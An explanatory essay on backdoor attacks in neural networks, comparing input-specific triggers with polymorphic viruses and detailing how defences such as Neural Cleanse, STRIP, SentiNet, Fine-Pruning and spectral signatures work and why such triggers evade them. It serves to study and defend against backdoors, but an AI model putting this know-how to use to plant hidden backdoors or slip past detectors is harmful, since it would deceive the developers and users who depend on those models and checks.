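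An offline scan can include heuristics and emulation, so the offline figure doesn't measure signatures alone. The last stage also measures more than behavioural detection, because products could still use their online services while the malware ran. The testers removed some older samples that every product detected, which makes the scan detection rates slightly lower than they would be on the full collection. Ten of the 20 products used one of three shared engines, so the products are not fully independent.

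The test therefore cannot show what share of malware each technique catches, but its results contradict the idea that checking files before they run has become unimportant. Behavioural protection matters because even a small share of a very large number of files is a lot of malware. Microsoft says its Defender antivirus blocks five billion threats on devices every month.

Microsoft's description of Defender shows how products now combine these methods. Its emulation engine examines a program's behaviour during emulation and the contents of memory at the end, combining heuristics and generic decryption in one run. A separate engine scans the memory of programs running on the real machine. Behaviour monitoring applies set rules to the sequence of actions a program takes, and reputation services check whether a file or web address has known links to malicious activity. Defender can also send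 a suspicious file to Microsoft's servers, which run it in an isolated environment and assess what it does.

Machine learning is used throughout this process, including in the emulator. According to Microsoft's *How artificial intelligence stopped an Emotet outbreak* (2018), Defender caught an outbreak of the Emotet malware in February 2018 with a model that classified files by the sequence of instructions they executed under emulation. Nachenberg's patent had used hand-written rules for the same purpose.

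Behaviour monitoring has become a standard addition to signature detection. A US defence configuration rule dated February 2026, reproduced in STIG Viewer's *Microsoft Defender AV must be configured to enable behavior monitoring* (2026), requires administrators to keep it on. In its documentation, Microsoft presents behaviour monitoring as a way to avoid relying solely on signatures.

Antivirus products also still need information about clean software, as IBM's and Symantec's engineers found in the 1990s. AV-Comparatives' *Malware Protection Test* (2025) warned that false alarms can increase when a computer is offline. Without a connection, some scanners apparently use more aggressive heuristics, and they cannot check a suspicious file against the maker's online list of known safe programs.

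## What makes a backdoor trigger input-specific

Scanners could detect polymorphic viruses because the decrypted body never changed. How a backdoor's triggers vary determines whether defenders have anything similarly fixed to look for. Researchers call varying triggers "dynamic", "sample-specific" or "input-aware", but often mean slightly different things by these terms.

Most later work relies on definitions from two attack papers, *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack* (Nguyen and Tran, 2020) and *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2020). *Lilith* (2026), a study of triggers that change after training, still cites these two attacks as its examples of input-specific attacks.

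### Three definitions

Suppose a model reads four-digit numbers and the attacker's trigger is an added fifth digit. A fixed trigger is always the same digit, such as 7. An input-specific trigger might be the last digit of the sum of the other four:

```
input    with fixed trigger    with input-specific trigger
1234     12347                 12340
5021     50217                 50218
9306     93067                 93068
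```

For images, Nguyen and Tran describe a trigger t as a pattern p together with a mask m, which sets where the pattern goes and how strongly it covers the image. Adding the trigger to an image x gives

B(x, t) = x ⊙ (1 − m) + p ⊙ m

where ⊙ means multiplying pixel by pixel. The image stays as it was where the mask is 0, and the pattern replaces it where the mask is 1. In *BadNets*, t was the same for every image. Nguyen and Tran call an attack input-aware if the trigger is a function of the clean image:

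t = g(x)

Taken literally, this includes fixed triggers, because a function can return the same value for every input. Nguyen and Tran therefore define a strict version with two further conditions. The first is diversity. There must be some number ε greater than zero such that, for any two different images,

‖g(xᵢ) − g(xⱼ)‖ / ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖ > ε

The double bars denote the size of a difference. If ε is 0.5, two images that are 10 units apart need triggers more than 5 units apart. The digit-sum trigger fails this condition because 5021 and 9306 both get an 8. There are only ten digits for 10,000 possible inputs, so some inputs must share the same digit.

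The second condition is non-reusability, which means that a trigger made for one image does not activate the backdoor on another. If f is the classifier and yᵢ is the correct label of xᵢ, then

f(B(xᵢ, g(xⱼ))) = yᵢ whenever i ≠ j

With its own trigger, g(xᵢ), the same image gets the attacker's chosen label instead.

Triggers that meet the second condition must differ from each other, because a trigger shared by two images would have to work on the first image as its own trigger and fail on it as the other's. But triggers can differ and still be reusable. A model that reacts to any fifth digit would accept both 12348 and 12340, while a model that checks the sum would accept only 12340. The triggers are the same for both models, so non-reusability depends on what the model has learned as well as on how the triggers look.

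Li and colleagues use a looser definition. They write G(x) for the triggered version of an image and T(G(x)) for the trigger it contains, and call an attack sample-specific if

T(G(xᵢ)) ≠ T(G(xⱼ)) for any two different images

The definition requires only that triggers differ between images, even by a single pixel. It does not address whether a trigger made for one image works on others, so an attack can satisfy it with triggers that all work on every image.

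### Putting one image's trigger on another

Both papers include a swap test, in which the researchers add a trigger made for one image to a different image. Nguyen and Tran ran theirs on handwritten digits, small photos in ten classes, and German traffic signs:

| Images | Accuracy on clean images | Attack success with the image's own trigger | Accuracy with another image's trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
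| Handwritten digits | 99.54% | 99.54% | 95.25% |
| Small photos | 94.65% | 99.32% | 88.16% |
| Traffic signs | 99.27% | 99.84% | 96.80% |

A high figure in the last column means the swapped triggers usually failed and the model gave the correct label. With swapped triggers, the model mislabelled 11.84% of the photos. Some of those errors were probably ordinary mistakes, since it also mislabelled 5.35% of clean photos. Even if swapped triggers caused every error, they would have worked on only about 13% of the photos outside the attacker's chosen class. The formal definition allows no exceptions, so none of the three models meets it exactly, but all three come fairly close.

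The result was similar when the attacker's chosen label depended on the image's true class. Attack success ranged from 93.16% to 98.47%, and accuracy with swapped triggers ranged from 89.40% to 94.34%.

Nguyen and Tran also tried a version for the photos that did not enforce non-reusability. It did as well as the original on clean images and on images with their own triggers, but its accuracy with swapped triggers was only around 10%. A model that gives every photo the same label would score 10% on ten equally common classes, so almost any trigger must have worked on almost any photo.

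Li and colleagues did not try to stop their triggers from working on other images, and only measured afterwards how often they did. They used 200 classes from ImageNet (a large collection of labelled photos) and pictures of 100 celebrities' faces. An image with its own trigger got the attacker's label 99.5% of the time on the ImageNet subset and 100% of the time on the faces. With a trigger made for another image, the rates were 23.3% and 98.1%.

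The triggers differed from one face to another but were almost completely reusable. The paper suggests that the model might generalise from one trigger to another because most faces have similar features, but it leaves the question for future work. The researchers had also aligned and cropped the faces, which presumably made them more alike. If this explanation is right, whether triggers are reusable depends on the images as well as on how the attack makes the triggers.

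Even at the lower figure, 23.3%, the triggers are still partly reusable. Nguyen and Tran counted correct answers, whereas Li and colleagues counted successful attacks. If an attack succeeds on 23.3% of images outside the chosen class, the model is right on at most 76.7% of them, which is clearly below Nguyen and Tran's lowest result.

Nguyen and Tran also assumed an attacker who controlled all of training, while Li and colleagues assumed one who could only poison some of the data. In a 2023 evaluation, Abad and colleagues tested Li and colleagues' attack with transfer learning, where a developer adapts a model already trained on something else. The attack succeeded at most 90% of the time, and at most 50% when 0.5% of the data was poisoned. The near-perfect success rates that Li and colleagues reported may therefore not hold for an attacker with little access.

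Li and colleagues' model must have learned some feature that the triggers have in common, rather than simply memorising triggers from its training images. When the researchers computed triggers for images of random noise, which look nothing like the training data, the attack still succeeded at least 99.9% of the time.

This may also help explain the result on faces. Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) argue in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* that a trigger can be unique in its pixels without being unique in the model's features, the internal values it computes from an image. Many different patterns can produce features in the same region, and the model then gives the same answer. Finding out whether the model treats two triggers differently takes a swap test, because comparing their pixels can only show that the triggers themselves differ.

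### Other triggers that vary

Several other kinds of trigger also vary, or are hard to see, without being input-specific in Nguyen and Tran's strict sense:

| Trigger | What differs between inputs | Does it work on another input? |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed patch | Nothing | Yes |
| Random pattern or position | The pattern or position, by chance | Yes |
| Source-specific patch | Nothing | Only on inputs from the chosen classes |
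| Faint fixed pattern | The change to each pixel | Yes |
| Fixed warp or filter | The change to each pixel | Yes, if the attacker applies the same warp or filter |
| Sentence structure, style or meaning | The words | Yes, if the new text has the same structure, style or meaning |
| Input-specific but reusable | The pattern, which depends on the input | Usually |
| Input-specific and non-reusable | The pattern, which depends on the input | Rarely |

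Random triggers are probably the easiest to confuse with input-specific ones, because their inventors called them dynamic. Salem, Wen and colleagues (2020), in *Dynamic Backdoor Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, trained models to respond to a whole set of patterns in a set of positions. For every input x, every pattern t in the set and every permitted position κ, the model M gives the attacker's label ℓ:

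M(A(x, t, κ)) = ℓ

Here A is the operation that adds the pattern to the image. The attacker can choose t and κ without looking at x, and a pattern copied from one image also works on others. The attack succeeded about 100% of the time. In one version the pattern depended on which label the attacker wanted, but not on the image.

Models that read code can have similar backdoors. *Backdoors in Neural Models of Source Code* (2020) compares a fixed piece of added code with "grammatical" triggers, which the attacker generates at random from grammar rules. Grammatical triggers vary from program to program, but they don't depend on the program's contents.

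A source-specific trigger is almost the opposite, since the trigger stays the same and its effect depends on the input. *Demon in the Variant* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a face recognition system that identifies a corrupt administrator as the chief executive when the trigger is present, but ignores the same trigger on anyone else. In one of the paper's experiments, the trigger worked on 97% of images from the chosen class and 12.1% of images from other classes.

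A careless swap test could mistake this class dependence for non-reusability. A trigger copied from an image in the chosen class to images from other classes would usually fail, much as Nguyen and Tran's triggers do. A tester could tell the difference by copying it to another image in the same class, where it would nearly always work.

Whether a trigger is invisible is separate from whether it is input-specific. An attacker can blend a faint copy of one pattern into every image, which makes the trigger hard to see but leaves it fixed. Li and colleagues tested such an attack for comparison, and it succeeded 95.8% of the time on the ImageNet subset and 99.1% on faces. Nguyen and Tran's attack uses input-specific triggers that are visible, and they called the patterns unnatural. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) accordingly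 treats dependence on the input as a separate question from whether a trigger is a patch, a blend or a transformation.

### Warps, filters and what counts as the trigger

Triggers that change the whole image are harder to classify as input-specific or not. *WaNet* (Nguyen and Tran, 2021), a later attack, used a slight distortion of the whole image as the trigger. The attacker chooses one warp, a map of how far and in which direction to shift each part of the picture, and applies it to every image. The attack succeeded between 98.78% and 99.86% of the time on four sets of images. Random warps did not activate the backdoor. On small photos, for instance, the model's accuracy was 93.55% with random warps and 94.15% without any.

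The same warp affects each image differently. Shifting part of a plain blue sky by one pixel changes almost nothing, while shifting part of a striped shirt changes a lot. The trigger is therefore fixed if it is defined as the warp, but differs for nearly every image if it is defined as the resulting change in the pixels.

Blending the same pattern into every image can change each image differently. Suppose brightness runs from 0 to 1, and an attacker replaces 10% of each pixel's brightness with that of a pure white pattern. A dark pixel at 0.2 rises by 0.08, while a bright one at 0.8 rises by only 0.02. Li and colleagues still call this attack fixed because they count the white pattern as the trigger.

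*BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a collection of attacks and defences for testing, classifies attacks as sample-specific or sample-agnostic, and as dynamic or static. It classifies WaNet as sample-specific but static, and the attacks from Nguyen and Tran's first paper and from Li and colleagues as sample-specific and dynamic. Of its 20 attacks, six are sample-specific, and three of those are also dynamic.

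Other researchers classify attacks differently. Wu and colleagues list ReFool, an attack that disguises its triggers as reflections, as dynamic, whereas *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors* (2026) classifies it as static because it uses several fixed patterns. When a paper claims to have tested a defence on "dynamic" triggers, the claim is therefore hard to interpret unless the paper names the attacks.

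Every backdoor has a fixed rule at some level, because the attacker needs a way to produce triggers. A more useful distinction is what someone would have to copy from one triggered input to attack another. They could copy the patch from a patch attack, or the single warp that WaNet applies unchanged to any image. With a non-reusable trigger, copying the pattern is not enough, and they would need the function g.

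Text triggers based on structure or style resemble warps in this respect. *BackdoorMBTI* (2024), a toolkit for evaluating defences, cites an attack called *Hidden Killer* whose trigger is the syntax of a sentence. "When the bell rang, the children left" and "When the rain came, the match ended" share a structure but few words. A style trigger could be archaic English. An attacker who rewrites sentences this way gets a different result for each original, but can reuse the same structure or style as the trigger.

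The trigger can also be a meaning. *Semantic-level Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) describes such an attack on models that generate pictures from written descriptions. One of its triggers is a scene in which a cat chases a butterfly in a yard, which a user can describe in many ways. To find out how specific the trigger was, the researchers removed the cat, the chase, the butterfly or the yard from the description and checked whether the backdoor still responded. A defender has no fixed wording to search for, although the scene itself is fixed.

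### How input-specific triggers differ from adversarial examples

When triggers are non-reusable, testing a change on other images no longer distinguishes backdoors from adversarial examples. Nguyen and Tran acknowledged that their triggers are hard to tell apart from the adversarial noise that affects all deep neural networks.

A backdoor still differs in that its maker knows how to use it. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), a theoretical study, includes this in its definition. The malicious trainer produces a model together with a secret key, and a procedure called Activate uses the key to turn an input x into a nearby input x′ that gets a different answer:

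x′ = Activate(x; key)

Anyone might find and exploit a naturally occurring adversarial example, but using such a backdoor requires the key. A defender who has only one strange input cannot directly observe whether the person who made it knew the key.

The same study defines non-replicability, which is stricter than non-reusability. A backdoor is non-replicable if seeing triggered inputs, even alongside the originals, does not help people without the key make new ones. The definition has to compare people who have seen triggered inputs with people who have not, because ordinary adversarial examples may be easy for both to find.

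If the model checks the sum in the digit-sum trigger, copying the 0 from 12340 onto 5021 fails. But someone who saw a few dozen numbers with their fifth digits could probably work out the rule and then attack any number. The swap tests in the two attack papers involve only copying, so they do not measure how hard it is to learn g from examples.

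## Why defences built for a fixed trigger miss input-specific ones

Many early backdoor defences look for a change that has the same effect on many different inputs, and treat finding one as evidence of a backdoor. This was reasonable in 2018 and 2019, when researchers designed these defences, because nearly all published attacks used a fixed trigger. Nguyen and Tran later designed an attack to get past the existing defences, as did Li and colleagues. Some newer detectors do much better, but these attacks' results against the older defences help to identify which step of each method needed a shared trigger.

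### How Neural Cleanse finds a fixed trigger

Wang and colleagues designed Neural Cleanse to check a finished model using clean images, even if the defender doesn't know what the trigger looks like or which label the attacker chose. They reasoned that a backdoor creates a shortcut. A single change normally has to be large to make a model label every dog, ship and lorry as a cat, but if the model has a backdoor for "cat", a change no bigger than the trigger is enough.

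The method tries each label in turn. For a label y, it searches for a trigger t, made up of a mask m and a pattern p as before, that minimises

L(f(B(x, t)), y) + λ·|m|   over all the clean images x

The first term is small when the model f gives the altered images the label y. The second, |m|, is the sum of the mask's values, which is roughly the number of pixels the trigger covers. The weight λ balances the two, and the method adjusts it during the search so that more than 99% of the clean images end up with label y. This step needs a shared trigger because the same t has to work on all of those images.

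The search produces one candidate trigger for each label. Neural Cleanse then checks whether any candidate is unusually small, using an anomaly index:

index = |size − median size| / (1.4826 × MAD)

MAD is the median absolute deviation, the median distance of the sizes from their median. The factor 1.4826 makes it comparable to a standard deviation when the sizes follow a normal distribution. The method flags a label if its candidate is smaller than the median and its index is above 2.

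Suppose a model has ten labels, and the candidates have these invented sizes in pixels:

```
12  47  48  49  50  50  51  52  52  53
```

The median is 50. The distances from it are 38, 3, 2, 1, 0, 0, 1, 2, 2 and 3, and their median (the MAD) is 2. The first label's index is therefore 38 / (1.4826 × 2), or about 12.8, far above the threshold. If its candidate covered 47 pixels instead of 12, the median and the MAD would stay the same but the index would fall to about 1, so the label would look normal even if the model had a backdoor for it.

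Wang and colleagues tested six backdoored models that recognised digits, traffic signs or faces. All six had an index above 3, and the matching clean models were all below 2. On traffic signs, where the real trigger was a white square of 16 pixels, the search found a pattern of size 14.7 in the same place. In two face recognition models that other researchers had backdoored by a different method, it found patterns much smaller than the real triggers and in different positions. These patterns still exposed the attacked label, so detection needs only some small change that works on every image, even if it differs from the attacker's trigger.

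Unlike a virus scanner, Neural Cleanse stores no signatures, and it can detect a trigger that nobody has seen before. But it still searches for a single pattern that works on every input, which is much like a signature.

The method also has trouble with some fixed triggers. On traffic-sign images of 32 by 32 pixels, Wang and colleagues found that it could no longer pick out the attacked label when the trigger was a square larger than 14 by 14, because the candidate trigger for that label was about as large as those for the other labels. In *Checkerboard* (2026), a faint pattern spread across the whole image gave indices of only 0.96 and 1.12. The search penalises the area a trigger covers, so it favours small patches. A defender therefore cannot conclude from a low index that the triggers vary.

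### Neural Cleanse and non-reusable triggers

Nguyen and Tran ran Neural Cleanse on their models for digits, small photos and traffic signs, and each model's anomaly index stayed below 2, the threshold for flagging a backdoor. They explained that no small pattern could activate the backdoor on every image.

The most useful evidence comes from the version of the photo model that did not enforce non-reusability, so its triggers worked on almost any photo. Neural Cleanse detected that model easily, with an anomaly index of 9.43. This suggests that making triggers look different is not enough to evade Neural Cleanse if they still work on other images.

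Li and colleagues' results are harder to interpret, because their triggers were partly reusable on ordinary photos and almost completely reusable on faces. They reported that their attack resisted Neural Cleanse better than a fixed patch or a faint fixed pattern did. But in a second set of tests, with a different network architecture, their face model had a higher anomaly index than the models with either fixed trigger. They still counted this as a success, because the pattern Neural Cleanse recovered looked meaningless. A poor match between the recovered pattern and the real trigger can make a backdoor harder to remove, but Wang and colleagues had already shown that it need not prevent detection.

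In their 2023 evaluation, Abad and colleagues found that Neural Cleanse detected Li and colleagues' input-specific attack on small photos in three network architectures. It flagged more than one label as the target, so a defender would have known that something was wrong but not which label the attack targeted. Reusability is a plausible reason for the detection, though the test did not isolate it.

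### STRIP and predictions that stay too steady

Neural Cleanse examines a model before use. *STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) tests each input while the model is running. It blends the input with other images and checks whether the model's predictions become uncertain.

In one example, STRIP blends a handwritten 8 with a 5, a 3, a 0 and a 7. The model gives quite different answers for the four blends, as expected when two digits overlap. The researchers then add the trigger, a small square in the corner that makes the model answer 7. The model then answers 7 for all four blends, because the square works whatever digits are in the picture.

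STRIP measures uncertainty as entropy. For the nth blended copy, the model gives each of the M classes a probability yᵢ, and the entropy of that prediction is

Hₙ = −Σᵢ yᵢ log₂ yᵢ

This is zero if the model is certain of one class, and about 3.32 if it considers ten classes equally likely. The score for the original input is the average over all N copies:

H = (1/N) Σₙ Hₙ

A low score is suspicious. To set the threshold, the defender calculates H for a collection of clean images and chooses a value that would wrongly reject, say, 1% of them.

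Some later papers describe this formula differently. Li and colleagues, for example, describe STRIP's measure as the entropy of the average prediction, which can give a different result. If the model is certain that one blended copy is a 3 and equally certain that another is a 5, each prediction has an entropy of zero, so the original formula gives zero and STRIP flags the input. Averaging the predictions first gives a 50% probability for each digit and an entropy of 1, which is much less suspicious. The original formula measures how unsure the model is about each copy, not whether the copies get different labels. In practice, uncertain predictions and differing labels probably occur together, since blended images are hard to classify.

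Gao and colleagues tested 2,000 clean and 2,000 triggered images for each task. On small photos and traffic signs, STRIP missed no triggered images at a threshold set to reject 0.5% of clean ones. On digits with the square trigger, it missed 1.85% at a threshold set to reject 1% of clean images. It could also detect a faint cartoon covering the entire image, the kind of large trigger that Neural Cleanse tends to miss. Ten blended copies were enough for the traffic signs, and checking them added about 6 milliseconds per image.

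STRIP is a form of behavioural detection, because it judges an input only by how the model responds and does not search it for a particular pattern. Behavioural detection helped antivirus companies deal with viruses whose code varied, so one might expect STRIP to cope with triggers that vary.

STRIP blends an input with clean images and flags it if the model's predictions keep low entropy. This can catch a reusable trigger, because a trigger that works on any image will usually also work on a blend of two. A non-reusable trigger has to match the image it is on, and blending changes that image. The backdoor then stops activating, and the predictions become as uncertain as they would be for a clean input, so STRIP misses the attack. Nguyen and Tran found that entropies for their triggered images covered much the same range as those for clean ones.

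The attack only has to work on the original input, so the attacker loses nothing if it fails on a blended copy. A virus, by contrast, has to infect other programs to spread, so a detector that looks for infection tests for behaviour that the virus cannot drop to avoid detection.

Gao and colleagues had limited their claims to triggers that work on any input. They thought an attacker who wanted an input-specific effect would probably choose adversarial examples as the easier option. Nguyen and Tran published their attack the following year.

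### Cutting out the suspicious part of an image

Other defences use a saliency map, which shows the parts of an image that most influenced the model's answer. *SentiNet* (Chou, Tramèr and Pellegrino, 2018) uses this map to cut out the most influential region of an incoming image and paste it onto a set of clean images. If the model then gives many of them the same label as the original image, the region probably contains a trigger.

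A large region could also change the answers by covering the object underneath. SentiNet therefore repeats the test with the region's contents replaced by an uninformative pattern such as random noise. A trigger should stop working after this replacement, whereas a region that only blocked the object will still block it. Across three kinds of attack, SentiNet detected 96.22% of malicious inputs on average and correctly passed 95.36% of clean ones.

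Chou and colleagues designed SentiNet to test behaviour, as STRIP does, partly because they thought attacks might be "too diverse in appearance for a signature-based scheme". But SentiNet pastes a region of one image onto others, which works only if the trigger is reusable. The method also depends on the trigger occupying one small, connected area.

Input-specific triggers can break both assumptions. Nguyen and Tran found that saliency maps for their attack spread over the image and did not pick out the trigger, probably because the model has to compare the trigger with the rest of the picture. The maps also failed to locate Li and colleagues' triggers, which are faint changes across the whole image. For SentiNet, Li and colleagues reported only the maps, not the results of pasting regions onto other images. Their test therefore shows that SentiNet would have trouble finding the trigger,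 but a faint fixed pattern across the whole image might cause the same trouble.

### Removing unused neurons

Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018), in *Fine-Pruning*, tried to remove backdoors without finding the trigger. Their defence runs clean images through the network and records how active each neuron is. It then removes neurons, starting with the least active, because a neuron that is inactive on clean images may recognise the trigger. Pruning stops when accuracy on clean images has fallen too far.

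When Liu and colleagues allowed accuracy to fall by about 4%, pruning alone reduced attack success from 99% to 0% on a face recognition model, from 77% to 13% on a speech model and from 98% to 35% on a traffic-sign model. They also showed that an attacker who anticipated pruning could make the backdoor use the same neurons as the model's normal task. They therefore added a second step, fine-tuning, which briefly retrains the pruned network on clean data.

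This method depends on a fixed trigger only indirectly. It doesn't test a trigger on more than one image, but it assumes that the backdoor relies on neurons the model hardly uses for clean images. Li and colleagues suggested that this is true of fixed triggers because a network needs only a few neurons to recognise one simple pattern. Recognising a different trigger on every image is more complicated and may involve neurons that the model also uses for clean images.

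Consistent with this, their attack still succeeded more than 95% of the time after they pruned 20% of the neurons in a late layer, while the success rates of the two fixed triggers dropped sharply. Nguyen and Tran pruned their own models to different degrees and found no point at which accuracy on clean images was substantially higher than attack success, so a defender could not disable the backdoor by pruning without also ruining the model.

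The second step, fine-tuning, may work better than the first, pruning. Li and colleagues describe pruning in their test but don't mention fine-tuning. When Abad and colleagues ran the full method against the same attack on small photos, attack success fell sharply even with no neurons pruned, so fine-tuning alone must have caused the drop. With more pruning, attack success stayed at around 10%, or chance level.

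Fixed triggers can be harder to remove in this way. Wang and colleagues retrained four models containing *BadNets* backdoors for one pass through a set of clean images, and attack success remained above 93% in all four. The two experiments used different models and amounts of retraining, so they do not prove that input-specific backdoors are generally more fragile, but they are evidence against the idea that such backdoors are stronger in every respect.

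### Looking for a common direction in the training data

Spectral signatures are not byte signatures, despite the name. They are statistical traces that poisoned examples leave in a trained network, and finding them requires the training data. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, first train a network on the suspect data. For every example xᵢ with a given label, they take its features R(xᵢ) from one of the network's later layers and subtract the average R̂ for that label. They then find the direction v along which these differences vary most, and give each example the score

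τᵢ = ((R(xᵢ) − R̂) · v)²

Examples far from the average in that direction get high scores. The defender removes the highest-scoring examples and trains a new network on the rest.

This works if the poisoned examples differ from the clean ones in a consistent way. Tran and colleagues proved that the score can separate the two groups reliably if

‖μ_D − μ_W‖² ≥ 6σ²/ε

Here μ_D and μ_W are the average features of the clean and poisoned examples, σ² is an upper bound on each group's variance in any direction, and ε is the fraction of examples that are poisoned. If 5% are poisoned, the condition requires the two averages to be at least about 11σ apart. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and Tran and colleagues say that the constant 6 is somewhat arbitrary.

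When the trigger was fixed, the method often removed every poisoned image from a set of small photos. After retraining, the network's error rate on triggered images was within one percentage point of a clean network's.

According to *SCRUB-FL* (2026), defences built for a fixed trigger assume that the poisoned examples share a consistent feature. If triggers instead shift the features in many different directions, the shifts may partly cancel out, leaving the average of the poisoned examples close to that of the clean ones. Each poisoned example could then be unusual without the group shifting in a common direction.

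When Li and colleagues tried the method on their attack, some clean images received unexpectedly high scores. They tested only 100 images, half of them poisoned, and had to write their own version of the defence. The method need not fail against input-specific triggers, because triggers with different pixels can still produce similar features.

### Testing the defences side by side

*The "Beatrix" Resurrections* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2022) compared several of these defences on traffic signs, against fixed triggers and against Nguyen and Tran's attack. It also included activation clustering, a method related to spectral signatures that sorts the features for each label into two groups and checks how clearly the groups separate. In the table, "found" is the share of attacked labels or triggered images that the defence detected, and "correct alarms" is the share of its alarms that were right.

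| Defence | What it flags | Fixed: found | Fixed: correct alarms | Input-specific: found | Input-specific: correct alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | Labels | 97.1% | 61.6% | 18.6% | 9.3% |
| Activation clustering | Labels | 96.5% | 88.8% | 74.4% | 6.0% |
| STRIP | Images | 86.7% | 97.9% | 23.0% | 41.9% |
| SentiNet | Images | 91.5% | 96.2% | 0% | 0% |

Against input-specific triggers, Neural Cleanse found 8 of the 43 attacked labels and raised 78 false alarms. Activation clustering seems to have found many more of the attacked labels, but only because it flagged so many labels overall, including about 500 of the 1,806 clean ones. STRIP did worse than flagging images at random, which would have been right about 50% of the time because half of the test images had triggers.

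Ma and colleagues were promoting their own detector and had to rebuild SentiNet and activation clustering from the published descriptions, so the older methods might have scored better with more careful tuning. But poor tuning is unlikely to explain such a large drop from fixed to input-specific triggers, especially since the same versions worked well on fixed triggers.

Researchers still use the older defences as a standard test for new attacks. In *Density-aware Sample-specific Attack* (2026), models with input-specific backdoors stayed below Neural Cleanse's threshold on three image datasets, and STRIP could not distinguish the triggered images from clean ones. Input-specific triggers also remain difficult for some newer defences. *Beyond Small Patches* (2026) presents a defence that compares parts of an image with stored representations of triggers. It reduced the success rate of an input-specific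 attack from 98.12% to 16.34%, and those of four other kinds of attack to between about 2% and 5%. According to the paper, the input-specific attack remained more successful because triggers specific to one image are less likely to match a stored representation.

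## Whether the two evasions are the same

The comparison with polymorphic viruses helps a defender only if the method that exposed those viruses has something to expose in a backdoored model. Set out as an argument, the comparison has four premises:

1. The detector relies on something that all copies of a virus, or all triggers of a backdoor, have in common.
2. The attacker makes that common feature vary.
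3. The attack must still work, so something else stays the same.
4. The defender can make the constant part appear by running the suspect program or model.

All four hold for polymorphic viruses, which is why generic decryption worked. Input-specific backdoors fit the first two well, but the difficulties begin with the third.

### What detectors look for and what attackers change

Signature scanners needed a run of bytes common to every copy of a virus, and mutation engines removed those common bytes. Nachenberg wrote that some engines could generate "billions of billions of billions" of different decryption routines.

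Backdoor defences needed a trigger shared across inputs. Hong, Carlini and Kurakin, in *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2022), observe that methods for identifying a backdoored model depend heavily on reconstructing its trigger. *Noise-Response Analysis of Deep Neural Networks Quantifies Robustness and Fingerprints Structural Malware* (2020) distinguished backdoors from adversarial attacks by their use of a fixed trigger that works on any image. It mentioned that triggers could in principle differ between classes, but concentrated on the most popular attacks, which used fixed ones. Nguyen and Tran published their triggers that differ from image to image in 2020 as well.

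The two kinds of attacker have to vary different things, though. A virus only has to change its bytes, but Nguyen and Tran's photo model evaded Neural Cleanse only when its triggers both differed in their pixels and were non-reusable, meaning that a trigger made for one image did not work on others. The backdoor's counterpart to a signature is therefore an effect that one trigger has on many inputs.

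The parts of a polymorphic virus are not interchangeable between copies either. In the notepad example, the instruction "shift each letter back by one" turns WJSVT into VIRUS, but it turns the other notepad's XKTWU into WJSVT, which is still gibberish. But an infected file contains both a routine and its matching body, so a scanner always receives a working pair. Someone who inspects a backdoored model has only the model, not the matching triggers, because the attacker keeps the means of making them.

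### What stays the same

Every copy of a polymorphic virus decrypts to the same body. In a backdoor with input-specific triggers, the counterpart to this shared body could be the rule that generates the triggers, the output the attacker wants, or a pattern in the model's internal values.

The function g, which generates the triggers, is the most obvious candidate for a backdoor's equivalent of a virus's mutation engine. *Lilith* describes earlier input-specific attacks as using one mechanism to produce triggers both for the poisoned training data and for later attacks. But a virus carries its mutation engine with it, so an analyst with one infected file can study the engine and have the virus produce thousands more samples. A backdoor attacker has no reason to release g, so the victim gets only a model that has learned to respond to the triggers g produces.

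The rule may not even have to stay the same. In *Lilith*'s experiments, the poisoned training data contained a single trigger, but attacks using a family of triggers that had never appeared in training also had a high success rate.

A defender who collects triggered inputs may be able to work out the rule behind them, depending on the backdoor. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) compares two theoretical backdoors in this respect. With the simpler one, anyone who has seen one triggered input can make many more. The other is non-replicable, meaning that seeing triggered inputs doesn't enable anyone to make new ones, but only if obfuscation hides the network's workings. Otherwise, anyone who inspected the network could find the attacker's secret key.

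The attacker's chosen output is constant in only some attacks. *Hypnopaedia-Aware Machine Unlearning via Psychometrics of Artificial Mental Imagery* (2024) distinguishes all-to-one attacks, which produce the same output for every triggered input, from all-to-all attacks, in which the output depends on the input's original class. An all-to-all attack on digits might make the model classify every triggered 3 as a 4 and every triggered 4 as a 5. Nguyen and Tran's class-dependent version still worked on most images, so varying the output need not make an attack much less effective.

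Even a constant output is weak evidence by itself. An animal classifier often outputs "cat" correctly, whereas few legitimate programs attach copies of themselves to other programs. The output becomes suspicious only when a defender compares the model's outputs on several altered versions of an input, as STRIP does.

That leaves the model's internal values. Let φ(x) stand for the values that an input x produces in one of the network's layers. An internal invariant would be some region R of possible values such that

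φ(B(x, g(x))) ∈ R for nearly all x, and φ(x) ∉ R for nearly all clean x

The triggers could then look completely different and still produce the same pattern inside the model. *LoneNeuron* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2022) showed that such a backdoor is possible. The researchers tested 1,000 internal patterns on each of 1,000 images, with 100 different pixel versions of every pattern, for a total of 100 million tests per network. The attack succeeded every time on image classifiers. But the researchers chose the internal patterns themselves, so the result does not show that ordinary training produces such a backdoor.

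*Lilith* found more generally that a new trigger's success depended on how closely its internal values matched those of the trigger used in training, and that the method of generating it mattered little. Each of these triggers works on many images, though, so the experiments do not directly test triggers that cannot be reused.

Some antivirus products use neural networks that read a program's raw bytes, and an attacker who plants a backdoor in such a network can make it pass malware as clean. *Lookin' Out My Backdoor!* (D'Onghia, Di Cesare and colleagues, 2023) compares a fixed byte sequence with a "latent" trigger, defined by the features the detector computes. In one detector, as many as 256⁵⁰⁰ byte sequences (about 10¹²⁰⁴) could correspond to one latent trigger. When the attacker knew everything about the detector, the backdoored version missed all 4,000 triggered malware files in the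 test. Neither STRIP nor MNTD, a method that trains a second classifier to recognise backdoored models, reliably detected the attack, so existing tools may miss a backdoor even when its trigger produces a constant pattern inside the model.

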